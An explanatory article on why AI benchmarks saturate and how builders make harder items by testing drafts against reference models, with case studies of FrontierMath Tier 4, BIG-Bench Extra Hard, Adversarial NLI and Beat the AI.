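# Building benchmarks that get harder each round by testing problems against a reference model

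## What is a benchmark, and why rebuild one against a model?

A benchmark is a set of problems that researchers give to different AI models to compare their results. Each problem, together with its answer key or scoring rule, is called an item. On most benchmarks, a program checks each answer against the key, and the main result is accuracy, the share of items the model got right. FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI, works this way. The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a small program that returns its answer, often a whole number. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none, even if the reasoning behind it was good.

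To interpret an accuracy figure, you need to know the chance level and the human baseline. The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options and close to zero when the answer could be any whole number. A score of 28% on a four-option test is therefore hardly evidence of ability. The human baseline is what people score on the same items, and it can be well below 100%. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, people scored 90.1% and the best model scored 50.1%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey of the field. For several other benchmarks, the report gives the best model's score as a percentage of the human baseline. On that scale, the best model on ClockBench would score about 56%.

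A benchmark is meant to tell models apart, and it can do so only in the middle of its range. A bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, and a very good model and an even better one both score 100%. Between those ends, the score rises along an S-shaped curve as models become more capable. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high, on the flat part at the top of the curve, that it no longer separates them.

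### From floor to ceiling in fourteen months

FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty, and Epoch AI announced the hardest, Tier 4, in July 2025. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*), or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI had not published. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 scored 0%, so the tier could not rank those three against each other.

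Scores then climbed. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, in a run described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI announced its next flagship model in September 2026, and the company's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 97.6%, which matches 40 correct answers out of 41. By 12 September, AI systems had solved every problem in the tier at least once and Epoch AI had declared it saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

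The first and last scores in that climb come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, so some of the early zeros may have been right answers marked wrong. These errors cannot account for much of the rise, though. Even if all 19 problems had been impossible to get right as first written, at least 29 of the 48 were sound, and o4-mini solved three.

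Another worry is that OpenAI's models may have learned the answers, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions. If they had, they should have done better on those 28. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro did worse, scoring 25% on them and 55% on the 20 problems OpenAI had never received. With so few problems, the gap may be noise, but it doesn't support the suspicion. Anthropic didn't have that access either, and its Claude Fable 5.1 reached 87.8% on the second version.

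Tier 4 is an extreme case of a general trend. Stanford HAI writes in its report that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". Its leading example is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI and to favor human experts, on which the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year. Stanford HAI also writes that harder tests stay useful for "only a few years", so "months" probably describes the fastest cases.

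*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks, testing whether the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores on each is larger than measurement noise. It estimates the noise in a score *s* on a benchmark with *n* items as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), then combines the estimates for the two models into the standard error of the gap. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a ratio *R*, and the saturation index is exp(−*R*²). The index is near 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and near 0 when their scores are well spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper classifies as high saturation.

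The figure of 29 is uncertain because it depends on the formula used. Akhtar and colleagues used √*n* in place of *n* so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results, which makes every test look noisier than the textbook formula would. When they switched to plain *n*, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact figure, and the general impression remains that a large share of well-known tests can no longer separate the top models. Age made less difference than one might expect. About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

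The index also shows that people use "saturated" for two different conditions. They may mean that a benchmark has little headroom left or, more strictly, that the top models score too close together to rank well. OpenAI's September table lists five models on Tier 4, with scores from 97.6% down to 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. With those scores and 41 items, the index is about 0.18, which is low, and the tier still ranked that autumn's models well. But it had lost its headroom, since a model much better than GPT-6 Astra could solve at most one more problem. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is also saturated in the stricter sense, because the six models in the same table all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Lost headroom alone is reason enough to act for someone who wants a test for the *next* model.

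### Retire the test, replace it or rebuild it

Saturation can be good news. If a test is valid and the best models score close to the maximum, then they can do the task, as Akhtar and colleagues say. Saturation becomes a problem when people still need the test to find out something else.

One such use is showing that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, which works only while the model fails the test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes what happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For earlier models, test results had let the company rule out ASL-4, a capability level in its safety policy. Opus 4.6 maxed out those tests, so Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own researchers on whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote colleague. They said no, but their opinions are much weaker evidence than a test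 that the model fails.

The obvious remedy is a new and much harder benchmark. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI argues that short, text-only, easily graded questions on which human experts beat the models no longer make useful benchmarks. New tests should give up at least one of those properties, even though this takes more time and money. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents such a test, made up of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalog of Erdős's problems, picked them for their significance and difficulty. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

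So there is plenty of headroom again, but four of the five models tied at zero, as most of the leading models of July 2025 had on Tier 4. Bloom chose problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and we can infer little from that about where today's models sit on the S-curve. A test can miss the useful middle range by being too hard as easily as by being too easy.

Some milder precautions seem to do little. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test items, though only four of the 60 were private, so the comparison is weak. Swapping multiple choice for open-ended answers also made no visible difference, and those two groups were nearly equal in size. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, as expected, since more items allow finer distinctions between models. The paper also recommends updating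 benchmarks continually, including by "adversarial data collection", which means gathering items that current models get wrong. Its evidence for this remedy is thin. It cites a few examples, such as Dynabench, a platform built for collecting such items continuously, and concedes that differences in benchmarks' ages make it harder to compare ways of building them.

### Using a model's failures to choose the problems

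To find out which items are hard for a model, the builders of a benchmark test their drafts on an existing model, called the *reference model*, instead of guessing. They use its successes and failures to decide which items to keep, drop or rewrite. One cycle of drafting, testing and then selecting or revising items is called a *round*. The builders can then run another round, often against a stronger reference model, in the hope of making the test harder each time.

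One way to handle an item that the reference model solves is *screening*, in which the builders discard the item and move on to the next draft. For example, if the item is "What is 17 + 25?" and the model correctly answers 42, the builders drop it. Screening changes which items are in the benchmark but not how any item is worded.

Or they can rewrite it, for example as "Add up the whole numbers from 17 to 25, leaving out those divisible by 3." The right answer is 126. The model answers 189, the sum of all nine numbers, because it ignored the condition. The builders keep the new version. Changing an item after looking at how the model handled it is called *refinement*.

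Screening can only find drafts that are already hard, so if the reference model solves 95% of them, the builders throw away 95% of what they wrote. Refinement can make a problem harder, but it can also change what the problem tests. The original item tested addition, while the rewritten one also tests careful reading, and the model's mistake was in the reading.

Benchmark builders have used a reference model in four main ways. Experts can revise whole tasks after studying how the model handled them, as they did for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. People can write items and see immediately whether the model answers each one incorrectly, as they did for Adversarial NLI, a test of judging whether a statement follows from a short passage. Software can filter an existing pool to remove items that are easy for the model. Or an AI system can write the items, guided by the reference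 model's errors.

All four raise the same doubt about whether the items have become harder in general or only for the reference model. The invented sum shows why. The reference model failed the second version because it skipped a condition. If that is a quirk of this one model, the item will be barely harder than 17 + 25 for another model. The answer key could also be wrong. If the writer had mistakenly entered 128, a model that correctly answered 126 would get no point, and a procedure that keeps whatever the model "fails" would keep this item. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath, so even problems written and vetted by experts can be faulty.

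The reference model's own score is a poor guide to whether a new round is harder. If the builders keep only the items that the model failed, its score on those items will be low whatever they are like. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare because the items have changed. For example, the corrections in FrontierMath's second version raised scores while leaving the ranking of models broadly the same, according to the summary in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Anyone who compared a score from May with one from July without knowing about the new version would have seen what looked like progress in models that had not changed.

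## How does a round of testing and revising work?

In February 2025 Google DeepMind released BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of 4,520 reasoning problems. Its builders replaced an older benchmark piece by piece, testing each new piece on two existing models and accepting it only when both scored below a fixed score. This makes it a convenient example of the whole procedure.

The older benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, was drawn by simple screening from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks pooled by researchers at Google, OpenAI and many other places. Each task is a family of similar items, such as 250 questions that all ask the model to count objects. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. Each task also had to have more than 100 items and answers that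 are easy to score.

By 2025 the best models had near-perfect scores on many of those tasks, as Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues wrote in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025). Screening the same items again would have left almost nothing, so the team replaced each of the 23 tasks with a much harder one that calls for a similar reasoning skill. Some of the replacements kept the old names, such as "hyperbaton" (a test of word order) and "movie recommendation", while others got new ones, such as "zebra puzzles" and "buggy tables".

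### The loop and its stopping rule

The team used two of Google's Gemini models as reference models. One was a general-purpose model. The other was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. For each of the 23 old tasks, the procedure ran like this:

1. Identify the reasoning skill that the old task tests, and draft a harder task for a similar skill.
2. Run both reference models on the draft and score their answers.
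3. If both score below 70%, accept the task and stop.
4. If either scores higher, look at how it reached its answers.
5. Change the task so that this method no longer works as well, or give up on the draft and write a different task for the skill. Then return to step 2.

The rule uses only a task's overall score, not results on individual items. A finished task has 200 items (one has 120), and a reference model may still solve well over half of them, and those items stay in the benchmark. Wrong answer keys therefore affect this loop less than they would affect item-by-item screening. In a 200-item task, one wrong key lowers the score by at most half a percentage point and probably changes nothing else.

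Luck also has less effect on a score from 200 items. If a model's true success rate on a task is 70%, its score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. The model could fall below a 70% cutoff by chance on a task where its true rate is 72%, but almost certainly not on one where it is 85%.

The rule sets only an upper limit, though, so a revision can make a task too hard. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored below 10% on seven of the finished tasks and 0% on two of those, "object properties" and "temporal sequence". Those two tasks can't distinguish GPT-4o from any weaker model. A lower limit, such as 10% for the general-purpose reference model, might have kept more tasks in the useful middle range, but it would have left less room for better models to score higher.

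### The case of the Boolean expressions

One of the old tasks asks whether a short logical formula, such as *not (True and False) or False*, is true or false. The part in brackets is false, *not* turns that into true, and *True or False* is true, so the answer is true.

Kazemi and colleagues tried to make the task harder by lengthening the formula, since every added *and*, *or* or *not* is another chance to make a mistake. This didn't help, because the model ran the expressions as Python. The task uses the same words as Python, with the same meanings, so a formula of any length is already valid code and working through it is mechanical.

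So they replaced some of the truth values with factual sentences. The formula above might become *not ((Canberra is the capital of Australia) and (nine is an even number)) or False*. The logic is the same and the answer is still true, but Python can't evaluate this line. The model has to judge each sentence, replace it with "true" or "false", and then work out the formula. GPT-4o scored 22.5% on the finished task, less than half the 50% expected from guessing on the old version, which had two possible answers.

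The team found this change by examining the model's method, which explained why lengthening the formulas had made so little difference. The score after the first revision showed only that the model still solved too many items. With the score alone, the natural response would have been to lengthen the formulas again, which would probably have failed for the same reason. Examining the method can also reveal that a model is getting right answers without using the skill the task is meant to test, which a high score does not show.

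But the old version of the task tested only logic, and the fixed version also tests whether the model knows some facts. Easy facts keep this effect small, but it adds up in long formulas. A model that judges each sentence correctly 99% of the time will misjudge at least one in about 18% of formulas with 20 sentences. Not every misjudgment changes the final answer, but some wrong answers will come from errors of fact. Someone who wants to know whether a model is bad at logic would have to read its answers.

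The fix also targeted one model's method of treating the formulas as code. For a model that never did this, the new version might be only slightly harder than the long one.

### What the loop demands of the tasks

Each round requires running two models on a whole task and then reading their answers, and some tasks need several rounds. Kazemi and colleagues therefore chose fast reference models, so that they could quickly see the result of each change. Fast models are seldom the strongest, however, so a task that both reference models fail can still be fairly easy for the best model available at the time.

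Answers that a program can check also save time. Running both models once over the finished benchmark produces 9,040 answers, far too many to grade by hand in every round. But a program can grade an answer only if it can extract it from the model's output. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports that extraction failed for 58.3% of the outputs of GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. That model scored 19.1%, about the same as the 20.3% of Meta's Llama-3.3 70B, for which extraction failed only 4.3% of the time.

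These two models have similar total scores, but their accuracy differs when only outputs with a readable answer are counted. Among those outputs, GPT-OSS 20B was right about 46% of the time and Llama-3.3 70B about 21%. Some of that gap may come from GPT-OSS 20B failing to finish the hardest items, which would raise its accuracy on this measure. Even so, a builder who saw only the total scores would think the models were equally good at the task. If the same thing happened with a reference model, the loop could stop at a task that mainly tests whether the model formats its answer correctly.

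The builders also lowered the score a model can get by guessing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* lists the number of answer options for 16 of the old tasks, and seven had only two. A model that knows the answer to 40% of two-option items and guesses the rest will score 70% on average. With ten options, the same model would score 46%. To get a model's score under the 70% mark on a two-option task, the builders would have to make the items hard enough that the model knows fewer than 40% of the answers, and much of its remaining score would be noise from guessing.

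Finally, they removed shortcuts, which are patterns in the items that give away the answer without the intended reasoning. If the correct option were usually the longest, for instance, a model could do well by picking the longest option. Shortcuts are especially harmful in a loop like this one, because a model that uses them keeps its high score even as the builders make the reasoning harder each round.

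### The results, and the average behind them

The finished problems have inputs about six times as long as those of BIG-Bench Hard, and models write about seven times as much in response. The longer responses suggest that the problems take more work, but length is only indirect evidence of difficulty because it also depends on the model. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, GPT-OSS 20B's typical output was more than nine times as long as Llama-3.3 70B's on the same problems.

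The scores were low. The best general-purpose model that Kazemi and colleagues tested scored 9.8%, and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, scored 44.8%. The reasoning model used as a reference scored 20.2%. Kazemi and colleagues warn that the tasks may be biased toward the particular failures of their two reference models, and that comparing those two with the other models isn't fair.

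All three figures are harmonic means, which are much lower than ordinary averages when a model's results are uneven. For *n* tasks with scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*, the harmonic mean is

*H* = *n* / (1/*s*₁ + 1/*s*₂ + … + 1/*sₙ*).

A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. The low score has more influence because the harmonic mean is calculated from reciprocals, and 1/10 is nine times as large as 1/90. The formula can't be computed if any score is zero, so the benchmark first adds one percentage point to every task's score.

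Such a strict average makes sense for a test of *general* reasoning because a model can't make up for failing at one skill by excelling at another. But the result depends heavily on a few tasks. GPT-4o's harmonic mean is 6.0%, while its plain accuracy over all items works out at 22.3%. Its three worst tasks, out of 23, account for about 70% of the sum in the harmonic mean's denominator.

A later rerun shows how sensitive this makes the harmonic mean. Inspect Evals' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a page in an open library of evaluation code, gives GPT-4o's results on all 23 tasks from August 2025. Its harmonic mean was 7.9%, up from the original 6.0%, although its plain accuracy was slightly lower, at 21.5%. The harmonic mean rose because GPT-4o got four more items right on the three tasks where it had scored 0% or 0.5%. Those four answers, out of 4,520 items in the whole benchmark, would alone have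 raised it from 6.0% to 8.2%. A difference of a couple of points between two weak models on this measure may therefore mean nothing.

For strong models the two averages are closer together. The version of the paper published at a conference in July 2025 gives plain accuracy in its summary, with 23.9% for the best general-purpose model and 54.2% for o3-mini. By either measure o3-mini was far ahead. Kazemi and colleagues write that it scored above 70% on four tasks, although their table of results appears to show five. If o3-mini had been a reference model, those tasks would have needed another round of revision. GPT-4o's best score on any task was 61%, on movie recommendation.

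### Where scores stand in 2026

LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard, as saved in May 2026, ranks nine models by developer-reported scores. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, is first at 74.4%. According to the same page, the best models achieve "only 9.8-44.8% average accuracy", which makes it look as if Gemma 4 beat the old record by about 30 points.

That comparison mixes the two averages. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) labels its result "micro avg", which means plain accuracy over all items. It should be compared with o3-mini's 54.2%, which makes the gain 20 points. The mistake is easy to make because Google DeepMind's model card lists the same score without labeling the average.

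| Model | Harmonic mean | Plain accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 22.3% | Inspect Evals, quoting the original paper; plain accuracy calculated from its task scores |
| Best general-purpose model, early 2025 | 9.8% | 23.9% | Kazemi and colleagues |
| o3-mini (high) | 44.8% | 54.2% | Kazemi and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | 19.3% | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 12B | – | 53.0% | Google DeepMind |
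| Gemma 4 31B | – | 74.4% | Google DeepMind |

Gemma 4's harmonic mean could be anywhere from slightly below 74.4% to far below it. If the model scored 0% on one task and about 78% on each of the others, its plain accuracy would still be about 74.4%, but its harmonic mean would be only 18%. Converting one average into the other requires the model's score on each task. Both averages are still in use. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) reports the adjusted harmonic mean as the official measure. It also says that even the strongest reasoning models "attain only modest scores", which was out of date by then.

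The rise is large even on the like-for-like measure. Gemma 4 12B, which Google says can run on a consumer graphics card, scored 53.0%, about the same as o3-mini. Much of the jump from Gemma 3 probably comes from the new models' ability to reason at length before answering, which Gemma 3 lacked. The general-purpose models already differed from o3-mini in the same way in 2025. Memorized answers are a less likely explanation. Gemma 4's pre-training data stop in January 2025, a month before the benchmark came out, although a later stage of training could still have included the problems.

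Gemma 4 31B also isn't among the very best models. Google DeepMind reports that it ranked 43rd in June 2026 on Arena Text, a leaderboard based on people's blind comparisons of answers. Stronger models would therefore probably score well above 74.4%, and that average is already over the limit that both reference models had to stay under on every task.

In *General365*, a paper on a rival benchmark of everyday reasoning problems, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on BIG-Bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard. They call both benchmarks "almost saturated", but also say that BIG-Bench Extra Hard still presents "substantial challenges", so "almost saturated" may be too strong.

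Their more useful finding is that the problems in BIG-Bench Extra Hard are very alike. For each item, they found the most similar other item in the benchmark and had Gemini 3 Pro rate how closely the reasoning matched, from 0 (independent) to 5 (essentially identical). BIG-Bench Extra Hard averaged 4.80, with 83.5% of its items getting the maximum, while General365 averaged 2.16. Part of this gap is inevitable, because an item in a benchmark with about 200 items per task will nearly always have a close match. But a model that learns to handle one pattern can still get about 200 more items right at once, so the benchmark is closer to 23 separate tests than to 4,520. Revising the problems didn't change this, since BIG-Bench Hard had averaged 4.71 before any of the revisions.

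## How do people write problems that a model gets wrong?

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* revised whole tasks. In an older method, called model-in-the-loop writing, paid online workers write one item at a time and try again if the reference model solves it. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) presented the best-known dataset made this way.

NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of judging how a statement relates to a short text. The text *entails* the statement if the statement must be true given the text, and *contradicts* it if the statement must be false. If the text doesn't settle whether the statement is true, the right answer is *neutral*. For example, one news report in the dataset describes a motorcyclist who left the road and hit a lamppost. The report entails the statement "The Lamppost was stationary", because lampposts don't normally move, but the reference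 model answered "neutral".

By 2019 the best models scored over 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI, the standard datasets for this task. People had written the statements in both without a model involved, and the statements contained clues to the answers. A model that saw only the statement could still get 71% on SNLI, where guessing would get about 33%. Nie and colleagues wanted items without such clues and a procedure that could keep producing new items as models improved.

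### From a text and a label to a finished item

The writer of the lamppost item received the news report and a target label, in this case entailment. The instructions called entailment "definitely correct" so that people with no training in linguistics could follow them. The writer had to produce a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently.

After each attempt, the writer saw the probability that the model gave to each of the three labels. These probabilities are more useful than just "right" or "wrong". For example, if a statement lowers the model's confidence in the right label from 95% to 60%, the model may well get a bolder version of the same idea wrong. If the model still answered correctly, the writer tried again with the same text and label, up to 5 times in the first round and up to 10 times in later ones. Once the model got a statement wrong, the writer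 explained why the label was right and what might have misled the model.

The item then went to two other workers. If both agreed with the writer's label, it passed, and if only one did, a third worker broke the tie. If the first two agreed with each other against the writer, their label replaced the original and the item could be used only for training. The team threw out items that nobody could agree on. Writers earned a bonus for fooling the model only after the item passed this check, so they gained nothing from a wrong label.

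The test set included only items that the model got wrong and that people had verified. The training set also included statements that the model had labeled correctly, which nobody checked. At the end of the round, the team trained a stronger model on the new training set and older data, then used it in the next round.

### Three rounds against stronger models

The reference model in round 1 was BERT, a language model that the team had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. For round 2 they switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model, and added the round 1 items and a fact-checking dataset to its training data. They trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt. With a single model, a writer who found one trick could have kept reusing it. But the copies shared a design and training data, so a trick that fooled RoBERTa models in general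 would still have worked.

In round 3 the team used RoBERTa copies that had also trained on round 2's items. The first two rounds had used short Wikipedia passages, and round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to instructions to test whether the models would still perform well on unfamiliar kinds of writing. Only a sixth of the test items in this round came from Wikipedia.

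| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors, before checking | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Model errors, verified | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Mean tries per verified item | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean time per verified item | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s | 337 s |

The models became harder to fool over the three rounds. The error rate is the share of all the statements people wrote that were verified failures. It was almost one in five in round 1 and one in twelve in round 2. It rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia passages it fell again, to 6.92%.

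Nie and colleagues also take the growing number of tries and the longer times as signs that the rounds became more difficult. Writing the items did get harder, but an item that took ten tries to find isn't necessarily harder to answer than one that took two. The limit on tries also doubled after round 1, which accounts for some of the increase in average tries from 3.4 in round 1 to 6.4 in round 2. The limit was the same for round 3's Wikipedia passages, where the average rose to 7.4 tries while the average time fell slightly.

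### How much the human check removed

The first two rows of the table also show how much the method depends on verification. In round 1, 38% of the model's apparent errors failed the check, as did about half in rounds 2 and 3.

The share grew because verified errors fell by more than half, while apparent errors that people did not confirm fell only from 11.4% of all statements in round 1 to 8.5% in round 2. If this pattern continues, label noise (wrong or disputable answer keys) will make up a larger share of apparent failures as the reference model improves. Skipping the human check to save money would then do the most damage in later rounds.

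Verifiers often disagreed even about the items that passed. On the development and test items, they matched the writer's label 86.1% of the time in round 1, 84.6% in round 2 and 83.9% in round 3. An item was included only if at least one of the first two verifiers agreed with the writer, which implies that the other disagreed on roughly 28%, 31% and 32% of the items. SNLI's agreement rate was similar, at 85.8%, so the disagreement comes from the task as much as from the method.

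Unanimous agreement among verifiers doesn't guarantee a sound answer key either. In one item from round 3, a man called Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing", and the statement to be judged is that he gave some of it. The writer and both verifiers labeled this a contradiction, because "some" usually suggests "not all". The model answered entailment, which is correct in strict logic. Another item's label was right in 2019 but is now out of date. It marks as true that the film *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, counting the 1978 original and the 2004 remake. A model that calculates the ages as of 2026 should get 48 and 22, and will be marked wrong for rejecting the statement.

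### Why BERT's score rose as the items got harder

After collecting the items, Nie and colleagues tested several models on each round's test set. The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is 33%.

| Model | Role | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, older data only | Reference model, round 1 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, plus round 1 | Reference model, round 2 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
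| RoBERTa, plus rounds 1 and 2 | Reference model, round 3 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa, plus all rounds | None | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet, plus all rounds | None | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

BERT's zero follows directly from the selection rule. On the later rounds it scored about 29%, so by its score alone the benchmark became easier after round 1. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with round 2's reference model, which scored 19.3% on its own round and 22.0% on the next. (It didn't score zero on its own round because each item had to fool only the copy picked for that attempt.)

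XLNet, another language model of the time, is a better comparison because it took no part in choosing the items. Its score fell from 67.6% to 50.7% and then to 48.3%, so the later rounds were harder for this model.

The first drop is large, and differences in the texts can't explain it because both rounds used the same kind of Wikipedia passage. The second drop is only 2.4 points, barely more than its standard error of about 2.1, and the texts also changed. Round 3 may be slightly harder because its reference model was stronger, or because news and fiction are harder to reason about than encyclopedia entries. XLNet's score on round 3's Wikipedia items alone would help separate these explanations, but the test set has only 200 of them, so the score would be uncertain by about 3.5 points.

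XLNet's results raise another doubt because it had trained on items from all three rounds. Round 2's writers worked against a model that had already trained on round 1, so the statements that fooled it were ones for which this training didn't help much. XLNet had the same training, so it may have had the same gaps. Every model in the table either was used in the selection or had trained on the training items.

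In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested recent models on all three rounds. The two best averaged 75.2% and 77.9%. OLMo 3 32B, an open model which they had not trained on the task, scored 74.0%, 61.1% and 56.8% on rounds 1, 2 and 3, so the rounds keep their order of difficulty even without special training. The top averages are closer to the ceiling than they look, because a single human verifier matched the answer key only about 85% of the time.

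RoBERTa's results suggest that the selection partly favored problems that are hard for RoBERTa in particular. After training on all rounds, RoBERTa beat XLNet by 6 points on round 1, but lost to it by 2 and 4 points on the rounds that had been screened with copies of RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues later tested many more models on datasets of this kind to see the extent of this bias.

The writers removed most of the old clues. A RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI and given only the statements scored at or slightly below chance on all three rounds. But when Nie and colleagues also trained such a model on the new dataset, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, so the new statements contained some clues too. On rounds 2 and 3, the same model with access to the texts scored only about 2 points higher, so it was getting almost nothing from them.

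### The kinds of reasoning that fooled the models

Two members of the original team and a colleague later studied the problems the writers produced. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), Williams, Thrush and Kiela had a linguist label all 3,200 development items with the kinds of reasoning needed to answer them correctly. An item could get more than one label, and the labeling took several hundred hours. The development items were produced by the same procedure as the test items. A second linguist labeled 200 of the items and agreed with the first on 92% of the decisions about the main categories.

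The most common category in every round was reasoning from outside knowledge or plausibility, as in the lamppost item. It applied to 58% of the items in round 1 and 64% in round 3. Reasoning about numbers, mostly dates and ages, fell from 40.8% to 38.5% and then to 20.3%. "Basic" reasoning, which includes negation, comparisons, and cause and effect, rose from 31.4% to 41.2% and then to 50.2%.

The large decline in number items in round 3 comes from the texts, since writers went on using dates whenever the text had dates in it. Numbers mattered in 39.7% of all Wikipedia items from the three rounds combined, but in 10.5% of items from how-to texts and 3.5% of those from fiction. For the totals to work out, the share among round 3's Wikipedia items must also have been about 40%. Williams and colleagues suggest that the small decline in round 2 may have happened because writers found that the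 model was bad at arithmetic with dates and the team trained the next model on those items, so the writers had to look for a new weakness.

The increase in basic reasoning between rounds 1 and 2 is better evidence that the writers changed tactics, because the type of text stayed the same. The further increase in round 3 is probably due in large part to the new texts, since basic reasoning's share was 54.5% in news items but, by the same calculation as before, only about 42% in round 3's Wikipedia items.

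The hardest items for the models tested were those that depend on working out who or what an expression refers to. Williams and colleagues also found that round 3's reference model did far better on Wikipedia than on other texts. On average it gave the right label a probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia items, against 0.22 to 0.26 elsewhere. They conclude that Wikipedia was the easiest source, but the comparison is unfair because most of the Wikipedia items came from earlier rounds, while all the items from other sources came from round 3, where an item got in only by fooling this model or one of its copies. That selection lowers the model's scores on the other sources, just as selection produced BERT's zero.

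### Beat the AI: three reference models side by side

Between rounds, Adversarial NLI changed the reference model, its training data, the limit on tries and, in round 3, the texts. *Beat the AI* (2020), by Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues at University College London, kept more of these fixed. It collected three sets of questions in parallel, each against a different reference model. The resulting dataset is also known as AdversarialQA.

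In the reading comprehension task, a writer saw a Wikipedia passage, asked a question about it and highlighted the answer in the passage. The model then answered the same question. The team compared the two answers using F1, a score based on how many words they share. If the writer highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", F1 would be 80%. Anything above 40% counted as a win for the model, and the writer had to try another question.

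The three reference models were BiDAF, which is an older design, BERT and RoBERTa. After training on SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions, they reached F1 scores on it of 77.5% (BiDAF), 90.3% (BERT) and 93.6% (RoBERTa). Each of the three new sets has 12,000 questions, including 1,000 for testing. The last two columns of the table below show how BERT and RoBERTa scored when trained on SQuAD alone, omitting each model's score on the set it was used to select.

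| Reference model | Writers' success rate | Questions other people could answer | Human F1 | BERT's F1 | RoBERTa's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9% | – | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7% | 28.9% | – |

Questions were harder when the reference model was stronger. BERT scored 60.5% on the questions that BiDAF got wrong and 28.9% on those that RoBERTa got wrong, though it was not the reference model for either set. People scored only about 5 points lower on the RoBERTa set than on the BiDAF set. This is cleaner evidence than XLNet's scores on Adversarial NLI, because the source of the passages and the original training data were the same for both sets. However, BERT and RoBERTa are closely related, so shared weaknesses may explain part of the result.

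The human check was more lenient here. Three other people tried each development and test question, and it stayed in if at least one of them gave a matching answer. The share that passed fell from 88.0% to 82.6% as the reference model improved. As Bartolo and colleagues point out, it becomes harder to tell whether a question is faulty or just difficult, and the check inevitably discarded some valid questions. The human scores in the table cover only the questions that passed.

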